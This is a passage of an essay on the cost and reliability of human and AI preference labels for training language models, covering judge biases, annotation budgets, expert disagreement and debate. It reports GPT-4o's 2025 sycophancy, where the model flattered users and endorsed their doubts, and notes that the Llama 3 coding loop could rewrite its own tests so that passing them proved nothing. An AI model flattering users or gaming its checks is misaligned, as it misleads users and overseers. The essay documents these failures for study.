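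Some of the biases have nothing to do with quality. When Lee and colleagues showed the judge each pair of summaries in both orders, the large PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, nearly always the first. The smallest version did so in 56% of cases, nearly always choosing the second. Averaging the two answers removes most of this preference, but it can't show which summary is better when the model chose only by position. The smallest model also agreed with people much less often, 62.7% of the time compared with 78.0% for the large model.

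Averaging repeated judgements from one model is not equivalent to combining judgements from several people. Lee and colleagues sampled 16 explanations for each pair and averaged the verdicts, but agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. By contrast, taking the majority vote of three people improved the labels that Stiennon and colleagues collected. The comparison isn't perfect, because the sampling method may also have produced worse explanations.

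Average scores can hide large errors. Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and a group of students to judge the same 266 pairs of responses from three tests. The table shows how often each judge preferred the response from the researchers' own model.

| Test | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Students |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlpacaEval | 83.9% | 95.1% | 78.5% |
| Evol-Instruct | 57.1% | 59.6% | 68.1% |
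| UltraChat | 61.0% | 73.5% | 46.3% |
| Average | 67.3% | 76.1% | 64.3% |

GPT-4's average is only three points above the students' because its errors largely cancelled. It was 11 points too low on Evol-Instruct and nearly 15 too high on UltraChat, where it preferred the researchers' model in most cases and the students did not. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this disagreement and conclude that GPT-4 could stand in for people.

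On a similar set of 400 pairs, the students agreed with one another only 55–58% of the time, while GPT-4 agreed with each of them about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, since ties were allowed. Because the students disagreed so often, a low rate of agreement with them does not by itself show that the AI judge is inaccurate.

Errors in AI labels can also be concentrated in particular subjects. Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, or on GPT-5.2's answers to the single general question wrongly flagged too many comments about border control and competition for jobs as hate speech. A company that used such labels to moderate a forum would remove some ordinary political criticism along with the hate speech, and buying more labels from the same model would not help.

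### What a small human sample can correct

People can measure an AI judge's bias on a small sample and correct the estimate for the full set. Suppose an AI judge compares 100,000 pairs of outputs and picks a new policy over the old one 60% of the time. People judge a random 1,000 of those pairs and prefer the new policy in 55% of them, while the AI judge picked it in 60% of the same pairs. The AI judge therefore overestimates the new policy's win rate by about five points, and the corrected estimate for the full set is 55%.

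This correction removes the bias, but how precise the result is still depends mostly on the human sample. If AI labels are practically unlimited and the correction weights them in the best way, $n$ human labels are worth:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{4a(1-a)}$$

Here $a$ is the agreement rate between the AI judge and people, and the formula assumes that both pick each policy about half the time. With 78% agreement, 1,000 human labels are worth about 1,460. With 90% agreement they are worth about 2,780, and with 97% about 8,590. An AI judge therefore saves a lot of human work in estimating an average, such as a win rate, only if it agrees with people almost all the time. Training a reward model is more complicated. The examples in Liu and colleagues' prompts show that a modest number of human labels can improve many AI labels used for that training.

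Simply combining human and AI labels may not help. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, people preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that was not significant. Lee and colleagues suggested that AI labels might be more useful in much larger numbers, or as a first stage of training before people judge the improved policy's outputs.

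These experiments support the claim that AI labels can match human labels on a particular benchmark. None of them tested the much stronger claim that AI labels need no grounding in human judgement. Lee and colleagues used human labels to choose their prompts and human raters to compare the policies. Bai and colleagues started from a model trained with human feedback. Even Cui and colleagues, whose dataset contains no human labels, needed people to find GPT-4's errors. To test the stronger claim, a developer would have to build and select a policy without any human judgements, and only then ask people whether it behaved well.

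The 2026 experiment by Hakimi and colleagues combined AI labels for training with human labels for testing. GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 comments for $28, and classifiers trained on nearly all of those labels outperformed classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels that cost $316. Several crowdworkers judged each of the 1,200 test comments, and an independent expert checked 120 of them and agreed with the majority on 88.3%. The expert agreed with the crowdworkers more than they agreed with one another, which gave the researchers a reason to trust the majority answer. The researchers copied GPT-5.2's instructions word for word from the guidelines they had written for the crowdworkers after a pilot with people showed that a single question did not work.

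## What developers report collecting and spending

The experiments described so far used labels that researchers collected for a test or took from public datasets. Developers of finished assistants have bought far more, and some have published counts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the figures for Anthropic's 2022 assistant. *Llama 2* (2023) gives a full count for Meta's chat models, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives shares by subject. NVIDIA released its comparisons publicly, and *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explain how people produced them.

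| System or dataset | Year | Human judgements | Who made them | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 2022 | Rankings of 4–9 responses to each of 33,207 prompts | About 40 contractors | About 13,000 demonstrations |
| Anthropic, assistant | 2022 | About 162,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers on MTurk and Upwork | Existing preference data, used before the comparisons |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 2023 | 1,418,091 comparisons | Annotators hired through vendors | 27,540 demonstrations and 1.5 million public comparisons |
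| Meta, Llama 3 | 2024 | Over 10 million annotated examples of all kinds | Annotators, including linguists and native speakers | Over 2.7 million coding examples written by models |
| NVIDIA, HelpSteer2 | 2024 | 10,681 pairs, with at least three people rating each response | About 1,000 people in the US | Responses mostly from NVIDIA's own models |
| NVIDIA, HelpSteer3 | 2025 | 40,476 pairs, with three to five judges each | Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions | Responses from 17 models |

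The Llama 3 total comes from the model card Meta published with the first Llama 3 models. It counts demonstrations and comparisons together, and Wang, Dong and colleagues noted that Meta gave no further details. They made a similar complaint about GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, whose developers trained on human preferences but published little about the data.

### One reading, up to 36 pairs

The counts in the table use different units. For InstructGPT, a contractor read one prompt and ranked between four and nine responses to it. A ranking of $K$ responses settles the order of every pair among them:

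$$\text{pairs} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Ranking four responses gives 6 pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. The 33,207 prompts in the training set therefore produced between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, and the upper figure is close to the number Meta bought for Llama 2. Ranking saves reading time because the contractor reads each of the nine responses once, whereas 36 separate comparisons would require reading 72.

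The pairs overlap heavily: each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When OpenAI first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning the particular examples and doing worse on new ones. OpenAI then treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example, which stopped the overfitting and saved computation.

Counting information gives a fairer comparison with Llama 2. A ranking of nine responses contains at most 18.5 bits, as noted earlier, and a ranking of four at most 4.6. OpenAI's rankings therefore held at most 152,000 to 613,000 bits, depending on how many responses people ranked each time, and Meta's two-way choices held at most 1.4 million. By this measure Meta collected roughly two to nine times as much feedback as OpenAI, although dividing 1,418,091 comparisons by 33,207 prompts gives a factor of 43. (Both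 companies also asked for some measure of how good or how much better a response was, which this calculation leaves out.)

OpenAI also saved labour by taking about 80% of the reward model's training prompts from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the system. Meta's annotators had to write a prompt before they could compare two answers to it.

### Why buy more than a million?

Even after this correction, it is unclear why Meta bought more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. People had preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a pretrained model 100 times larger, and Anthropic had built a working assistant with 162,000 comparisons.

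One possible reason is that more labels were still improving the reward model. Meta retrained reward models of several sizes as each week's labels arrived, and found that accuracy had not levelled off by the end. Accuracy also kept rising in the earlier summarisation experiments, but each equal gain took twice as many new labels as the one before. Meta's finding therefore shows that another million comparisons would have helped a little, but not that they would have been worth the price.

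*Llama 2* also treats higher reward model accuracy as leading directly to a better assistant, other things being equal. The POLAR experiments give reason to doubt this, because reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of clearly different quality.

Many comparisons also taught the reward model very little. Meta asked annotators how much better the chosen response was. On new helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness reward model scored the chosen response higher 80.7% of the time when annotators had called it "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing, when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs in the top two of four levels of preference. A developer can therefore pay for many more comparisons than it uses.

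The need for fresh comparisons is a second reason. Meta warned that the reward model's accuracy could fall quickly as the assistant's outputs changed, so it gathered new comparisons from the latest version of the assistant before each round of training. It trained five versions of Llama 2 this way and ran six rounds for Llama 3. This is the recurring cost of online feedback predicted in the agenda. Old comparisons were still of some use, though. In each Llama 3 round, Meta trained the reward model on everything collected so far and used only the newest batches for direct preference optimization.

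However, the need for fresh labels doesn't fully explain why Meta collected over a million comparisons. Anthropic also needed new labels with each update, but far fewer. It updated its assistant roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons from the updated models, or about 4,400 a week. Meta averaged about 284,000 for each of the five versions.

Breadth is a third possible explanation. Meta collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety, under different instructions, and trained a reward model for each. Its conversations were also longer, with an average of 799 tokens per example in the Llama 2 data, compared with 252 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. But new subjects and languages made up only a small part of what Meta bought a year later. General English accounted for 82% of the Llama 3 comparisons, coding for 7%, reasoning and tool use for 6%, and other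 languages for 5%. The general category covers a wide range of requests, so these shares somewhat understate the variety.

The last explanation is that Meta had plenty of money. Nothing in its papers tests this directly, but Meta did limit how many demonstrations it bought. It set aside millions of demonstrations from outside datasets, found that a smaller number of its own gave better results, and stopped at 27,540. It had also compared 180 human-written answers with the model's own and found the model's were often just as good, so it concluded that annotators' time was better spent on comparisons.

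Of the four explanations, continued gains and the need for fresh labels have the most direct support. None of the four establishes that Llama 2 needed 1.4 million comparisons, since a purchase shows only what a developer thought was worth buying at the time. To test whether Llama 2 needed that many, Meta would have had to train the same assistant on, say, a tenth of the comparisons and ask people to judge both versions.

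### Ten thousand careful pairs

HelpSteer2 shows that a much smaller dataset can still be effective for training reward models. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each of four public datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% |
| Open Assistant | 79.1% |
| Anthropic's comparisons | 73.9% |
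| The first HelpSteer dataset | 66.1% |

HelpSteer2 has about a tenth as many pairs as Anthropic's public dataset. Replacing Llama 3 with NVIDIA's own 340-billion-parameter model raised the score to 92.0%, the best on the benchmark at the time.

Compared with a conventional dataset, this one saved much less labour than its small number of pairs suggests. At least three people rated every response on five qualities, such as correctness and coherence, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed strongly. In the first HelpSteer dataset, only one person had rated each response. Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, had at least two people review every annotation and removed the work of people who often disagreed with others. NVIDIA and Scale AI threw out about half of all the annotations. If the finished dataset keeps three ratings for each of its 21,362 responses, it contains about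 64,000 ratings, and people must have made roughly 128,000.

The extra work improved the labels. Agreement on helpfulness, where 1 is again perfect agreement, rose from 0.47 in the first annotations to 0.71 after annotators received clearer guidelines and reviewers did their checks. But better labels don't fully explain the benchmark results. HelpSteer2's responses came from stronger models than Anthropic's did in 2022, and its reward models were trained to predict five numerical scores, which contain more information than a single choice. A year later, Wang, Zeng and colleagues stopped using the benchmark because top models scored above 95% and some of its questions favoured models trained on GPT-4's judgements.

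HelpSteer2 also left out tasks that its annotators could not judge. They spoke English and had no particular knowledge of programming, so NVIDIA removed prompts that were in other languages or contained code. It had to recruit different annotators to include those tasks in HelpSteer3. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for other languages. They could search the internet but not consult a language model, and they wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice.

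The resulting dataset had 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many as NVIDIA's previous set of comparisons, and 54% of them came from the three specialist groups. Reward models trained on the new data scored 82.4% and 73.7% on two harder benchmarks, about ten points above the best earlier reward models. Much of the growth in data came from covering more fields. A pretrained model may need only a few thousand careful judgements in a field, but a developer who wants an assistant for many fields has to pay for judgements in each one.

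### Where people did less of the work

Meta relied on models for much of the remaining Llama 3 data. It said intensive human annotation could in theory fix the model's coding mistakes, but it chose model-generated examples because they were cheaper, easier to produce in bulk and not limited by annotators' expertise.

About a million of the coding examples came from a loop that needed no human judge:

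1. A model wrote a programming problem, using a random piece of existing code as inspiration.
2. It wrote a solution and a set of unit tests.
3. Software checked the solution for errors and ran the tests.
4. If anything failed, the model read the error messages and tried again.
5. Meta kept only the examples that passed every check.

About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and correct after revision. The checks were needed because training the largest model on its own unchecked output had not helped and sometimes made it worse. The model could also rewrite its own tests, so passing them did not guarantee a correct program.

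Human annotations made up 2.4% of the multilingual demonstrations. The rest came from existing language datasets, translated reasoning problems, and answers generated by a model and selected by a reward model. For a typical prompt, the model generated 10 to 30 answers and the reward model selected the best for the next model to be trained on. Preferences learned from one set of human comparisons were thus used to select from a much larger set of answers.

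Llama 3's annotators also did more than compare responses. After choosing the better of two, an annotator could edit it directly or tell the model how to improve it. The edited version ranked above both originals, so Meta got three ranked responses and a new demonstration from one sitting.

### The price of InstructGPT

OpenAI published the amount of labour used for InstructGPT as well as the number of labels. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, Schulman and Wu report that fine-tuning took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. That averages 500 hours for each of 40 contractors, or about three months of full-time work.

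The contractors ranked responses to 51,094 prompts, including those OpenAI held out for validation, and the dataset also contains 14,378 demonstrations. If all 20,000 hours went into these rankings and demonstrations, each took about 18 minutes on average. Contractors who ranked responses also scored each one from 1 to 7 and answered questions about it, such as whether it contained made-up facts. At the $10 an hour that the 2018 agenda assumed, 18 minutes would cost about $3, or between 8 and 51 cents per pair of responses. Google's list price for comparing two short summaries was 67 cents in 2023.

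The computing figures need converting before anyone can set them beside wages. OpenAI measured computing in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a day's work for a machine that does $10^{15}$ calculations a second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, and the two main stages of fine-tuning took 4.9 and 60. Suppose a GPU manages a tenth of a petaflop per second in practice and rents for $2 an hour:

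Fine-tuning: 64.9 × 10 GPUs × 24 hours × $2 = about $31,000

Pretraining: 3,640 × 10 GPUs × 24 hours × $2 = about $1.7 million

Feedback: 20,000 hours × $10 = $200,000

On these assumptions, people's time cost more than six times as much as the computing for fine-tuning. In the 2017 Atari experiments, labels cost less than 1.5 times as much as the computing. So OpenAI's "less than 2%" covers only computing. Feedback would have added about 11% to the cost of pretraining at this wage, and 34% at $30 an hour. GPT-3's developers used older hardware, which probably made pretraining more expensive than assumed here and would lower both percentages.

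OpenAI warned, as the 2018 agenda had, that developers might not adopt an alignment method that cost too much. By that standard InstructGPT was a success, because customers preferred it and OpenAI concluded that the cost of alignment was modest relative to pretraining. The InstructGPT paper gives one reason the cost stayed low. The model followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, though both were rare in its training data, so people did not have to supervise every task separately, which the paper says would have been "prohibitively expensive".

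### From crowdworkers to experts

Much of the labour that developers want now costs more than $10 an hour. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), Scale AI set pay based on the project, the skills required and local living costs. The feature article *Feeding the machine* reports pay of around $30 an hour on the annotation platform of Surge AI, another large supplier. Experts who work through Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and engineers for AI developers, earn up to $100 an hour, according to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), which relays reporting by Business Insider. Surge AI's rates range from $20 an hour to as much as $500 for the rarest skills.

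These suppliers have grown into large businesses. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025) gives 2024 revenues of over $1 billion for Surge AI and $870 million for Scale AI, and reports that Surge had charged two to five times Scale's rates. The Wikipedia article *Surge AI* gives Surge's 2024 revenue as $1.2 billion. Both companies are private, so these figures are less certain than a listed company's accounts.

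Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of AI models, according to a financial document obtained by The Information, a technology news site, and reported by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. By the middle of the year, the company's revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Mercor pays contractors 60–70% of what it bills, and that these payments exceed $4 million a day.

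Even at the top rate of $100 an hour, $4 million a day buys 40,000 hours, so Mercor pays for at least twice as much human work each day as InstructGPT took in total. The amount of human work has grown sharply as models have improved.

Revenue is a poor guide to the demand for comparisons, however, because these companies sell several kinds of work. A lawyer hired to help train a model could do any of the following:

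- *Preference labels.* The lawyer reads two draft contracts and picks the better one.
- *Demonstrations.* The lawyer writes a contract for the model to imitate.
- *Rubrics and evaluations.* The lawyer lists what a good contract must contain.
- *Training environments.* The lawyer helps engineers to recreate the software of a law firm, along with tasks and checks, so that an agent can practise there.

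The agenda mainly concerned preference labels. Rubrics and environments, like the automatic checks described earlier, let developers reuse one piece of human work for many outputs. A rise in spending on environments could even mean that developers need fewer comparisons.

Mercor has been moving in that direction. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a start-up that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. In *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, Dina (2026) described Mercor's business as pairing experts with laboratories that need human judgement. But when the company announced in November that investors had valued it at $20 billion, its chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote mostly about evaluations, training after pretraining, and practice environments in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. Neither source breaks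 Mercor's revenue down by type of work. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg mention lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates who grade models' answers, so people still judge some outputs directly.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in 2025 that human labels must still be valuable, because laboratories with the strongest language models keep hiring specialists. Mercor's growth since then fits that argument and is good evidence that developers expect expert work to improve their models enough to justify its cost. It doesn't show how much of that work a reward model requires.

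### Two budgets

The table below estimates the cost of a generalist dataset and an expert dataset by multiplying judgements, time and wage, as before. The generalist dataset has as many comparisons as Meta bought for Llama 2, and the expert dataset has as many pairs as HelpSteer3, with three judges for each pair. The assumed time and wage are five minutes per judgement at $30 an hour for a generalist, and half an hour at $100 an hour for an expert. The last row adds the supplier's share, assuming contractors receive 65% of the bill.

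| | Generalist dataset | Expert dataset |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judgements | 1,418,091 | 121,428 |
| Hours of work | 118,000 | 61,000 |
| Pay | $3.5 million | $6.1 million |
| Supplier's bill | $5.5 million | $9.3 million |

The expert dataset has less than a tenth as many judgements but costs 70% more, because each judgement costs 20 times as much. Neither total includes discarded judgements. If the developer discarded half of what it collected, as NVIDIA and Scale AI did for HelpSteer2, both totals would double.

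In the same period, Meta used 7.7 million GPU-hours to pretrain the first two Llama 3 models, according to its model card. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $15.4 million. The generalist dataset would cost about a third as much, and the expert one about 60% as much. Meta's 10 million annotated examples would have matched that total at $1.54 each, or about three minutes of work at $30 an hour. If annotators took longer than that on average, annotation cost more than pretraining.

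A frontier developer with a far larger computing budget could easily afford either dataset. But the cost depends heavily on the time per judgement. Half an hour is enough to check a page of medical advice, but not to review a large change to a program or a long legal brief. If each expert needed three hours per pair, the same 40,476 pairs would take 364,000 hours and the supplier would charge $56 million, nearly four times the cost of pretraining both models.

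## How good the human judgements are

Buying more judgements helps a developer only if they reflect what people want. More labels do not correct a bias that many judges share, such as the 2019 labellers' preference for copied summaries. Recent evidence of such biases comes from ordinary raters, specialists and the users of a finished product.

### Three scores for one greeting

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some answers in preference datasets express no preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people without an opinion will often give one when asked, and that rewording the question can change their answer. The paper proposes four checks on annotators, which compare a person's scores for the same item at different times, for the same item in different words, for items in a different order, and for different items that involve the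 same value.

The researchers ran the first two checks on existing data. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' responses, one person gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical response at least 15 points apart. They judged that the person had no real preference about the content in 25 of these cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. These counts don't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected only cases with large differences.

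PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, allows a better estimate. It included three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. Each person's scores for the two versions were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

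To find out whether inconsistency affects the final labels, the researchers calculated a ratio for each person and each type of harm:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's scores within one type of harm}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that person's scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's scores for one type of prompt, such as self-harm, vary as much as a random selection of their scores. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

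But this ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their own answers. Someone who gives 10 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request that encourages it will have high variance in that category, even though both scores are sensible. The filter may remove some careful annotators and keep others who react to the topic alone. The appendix reports that, in simulated panels of five, 17 verdicts changed with only the more consistent half of annotators and 11 with only the less consistent half. It doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. The experiment is good evidence that a small panel's verdict depends on who sits on it, but weaker evidence that the stricter annotators were right.

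Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, which covers much of ordinary RLHF. They also leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce a better reward model. Their checks don't detect consistent differences in how people interpret a criterion, so a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass every check, as will a person who always takes it to mean "informative".

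### Psychiatrists with different standards

Hiring specialists does not remove that kind of disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health. After discussing the rubric and practising together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

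The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or above are excellent. Across all the qualities, the value for a single rating was 0.269, so about 73% of the variation came from differences between raters and from measurement error.

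Averaging raises the reliability. If one expert's rating has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ experts has:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.269$ and three experts, the formula gives 0.525, the value that Jafari and colleagues report. The last column of the table lists the formula's estimates of how many experts an average would need to reach 0.75.

| Quality | One expert | Average of three | Experts needed for 0.75 |
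|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 8 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 12 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 14 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 32 |

A developer could in principle pay 32 psychiatrists to rate each response. The average would then be stable, but it might not reflect a standard that any of them would apply to a patient. On boundaries, one psychiatrist gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another only required a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. When the more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2 in 96% of cases, and the average of those two scores, 3, represents neither view.

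Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would settle such differences. The experts had understood the rubric, and they could have agreed only if one of them had given up a defensible clinical position. They also disagreed more about responses on suicide than about those on ADHD, by a small but statistically significant margin. The labels were therefore less reliable for suicide, where mistakes could do the most harm.

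The effect on a reward model trained on comparisons is less certain. If one expert marks everything a point lower, the difference disappears when that expert compares two responses. But the stricter psychiatrist's scores for boundaries would produce a tie in at least 85% of pairs, so they would contribute almost nothing about boundaries. The study also had only three experts, and each rated a response only once, so Jafari and colleagues could not measure how often an expert would disagree with their own earlier rating.

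### Thumbs-up from ChatGPT users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

Part of the training signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Such ratings cost a developer almost nothing. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand had clicked a button once a week, OpenAI would have received 1.5 million ratings in three weeks, more than the number of comparisons Meta bought for Llama 2.

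OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and was "likely amplifying the shift we saw".

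OpenAI did not say that the ratings alone caused the problem. It said the signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It did not say how many ratings it used or how much weight it gave them, and it published no test of the update without them. Plentiful feedback did not prevent the failure and probably contributed to it, but OpenAI's account does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

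The same preference for agreeable answers may also have hidden the fault before release. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went by the users' response. It later said this was "the wrong call". A larger trial of the same kind would have measured users' immediate approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the advice was good for them.

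### Judging work that takes hours

A user can at least tell whether an answer is pleasant, but many of the tasks developers now want to train models on are much harder to assess. The 2018 agenda was based on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Even so, judging can take an expert several hours.

Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments from his time at OpenAI, described judges as answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions, with no known correct answers to check against. Developers can compare ordinary judges with better-qualified experts, but at some point no better expert will be available. Leike suggested planting flaws in outputs so that researchers know which version is worse, although realistic flaws are difficult to write.

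One experiment used weaker models as stand-ins for people who cannot fully judge a stronger model's work. Large models trained on a small model's labels often outperformed the small model on ordinary language tasks, but barely did so on reward modeling. Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale to models more capable than their judges, but cautioned that people differ from small models. Another experiment trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right. As its performance improved, its solutions became harder to judge, and people given 45 seconds to check each one became less accurate.

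AI assistance is the agenda's main answer to this difficulty. OpenAI trained a critic model to point out bugs, and it found more planted bugs than ChatGPT did. People's average accuracy at spotting faulty programs rose when they used the critic, but the results, which Leike summed up as "a resounding 'maybe'", were too noisy to rule out chance.

A larger experiment at Google DeepMind gave a clearer result. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, and compared their verdicts with labels from high-quality raters. An AI checker searched the web and gave 50 verdicts on each sentence. Its confidence was the share of valid verdicts that agreed with the majority. People took over on the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less.

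| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with people on the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and evidence | 91.3% |

Search results and quotations alone helped people when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

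Practice may explain some of the last two-point gain, because many of the assisted raters could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, the combined accuracy reached 90.3% with unassisted human raters. By then the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence lowered it.

The experiment also recorded how long this work takes. People checked about 25 sentences an hour at first, and about 15 an hour when they had only the harder sentences and the AI's evidence. Suppose a developer wants 10,000 comparisons, about as many as in HelpSteer2, and each one involves two answers of 20 sentences. Five people check every sentence, at the $30 an hour assumed earlier for a generalist:

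10,000 comparisons × 40 sentences × 5 people = 2 million checks

2 million checks ÷ 25 per hour = 80,000 hours, or $2.4 million

Each comparison takes eight hours and costs $240, compared with 67 cents for a pair of short summaries in 2023. The number of comparisons is modest, yet the total is four times the human work that went into InstructGPT, and it covers only factual accuracy. If people check just the 15% of sentences that the AI is unsure about, the cost falls a long way:

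300,000 checks ÷ 15 per hour = 20,000 hours, or $600,000

The AI's 50 attempts per sentence add computing costs, which offset some of the savings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also points out that methods for improving AI labels often bring human experts back to design rubrics and curate data.

### What instructions, debate and voting can fix

All these problems are arguably tractable. The psychiatrists' largest disagreement came partly from one expert's simple rule that a response must say it comes from an AI and not a professional. Hundreds of ratings had shown only that this expert was strict, and an interview of about an hour revealed why. A developer who knows the rule can decide openly whether to adopt it, then use a rubric to apply that decision to every response. Jafari and colleagues similarly recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before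 they start, and averaging ratings only for qualities on which the experts agree well enough.

Checking annotators for consistency is also cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. Repeating items can identify annotators who answer at random, but it can't detect a bias that an annotator applies every time.

Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right, may help people judge questions they cannot answer unaided. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They collected 507 human judgements across their experiments and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate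 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when several judges' answers were combined in a weighted vote. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer, which the researchers used to imitate ordinary RLHF, brought no improvement.

These are real gains from a low base, since guessing would score 50%, but labels of this quality are poor training data. By the earlier formula, a label with 57.6% accuracy carries about 0.017 bits, compared with 0.36 for the 2020 summaries, so a developer would need over 20 times as many labels to get the same information. The weighted vote gives about 0.07 bits, roughly four times as much as one judge after a debate, but each verdict takes several people's time. Both figures would be lower if the judges shared a false belief.

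### Whose preferences count

Even perfect judges may want different things, and Leike and colleagues had allowed that this could change how much feedback an agent needs.

The psychiatrists give a sense of the range. A developer could average their ratings into one reward model, or train a separate model for each expert. By the square-root rule, three unrelated reward models need about three times as many comparisons as one. A shared model with a small adjustment for each expert might need far fewer. With 4,096 features and experts who differ on only 20 of them, the earlier result for sparse preferences suggests something like:

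4,096 + 3 × 166 = 4,594

That is about 12% more than for a single reward, instead of 200% more. The calculation is only an illustration, because Jafari and colleagues trained no reward models and nobody knows how much the three psychiatrists' standards overlap.

Disagreements about facts need different treatment, since a developer would not want a separate reward for each group's false beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes a 2025 experiment with people who held opposing views about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy on factual claims by 6.9% overall. AI judges that imitated people's backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. That higher accuracy is useful for checking facts, but it also means the imitations did not answer as the people did, which is a reason for caution about using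 them in place of asking a group what it wants.

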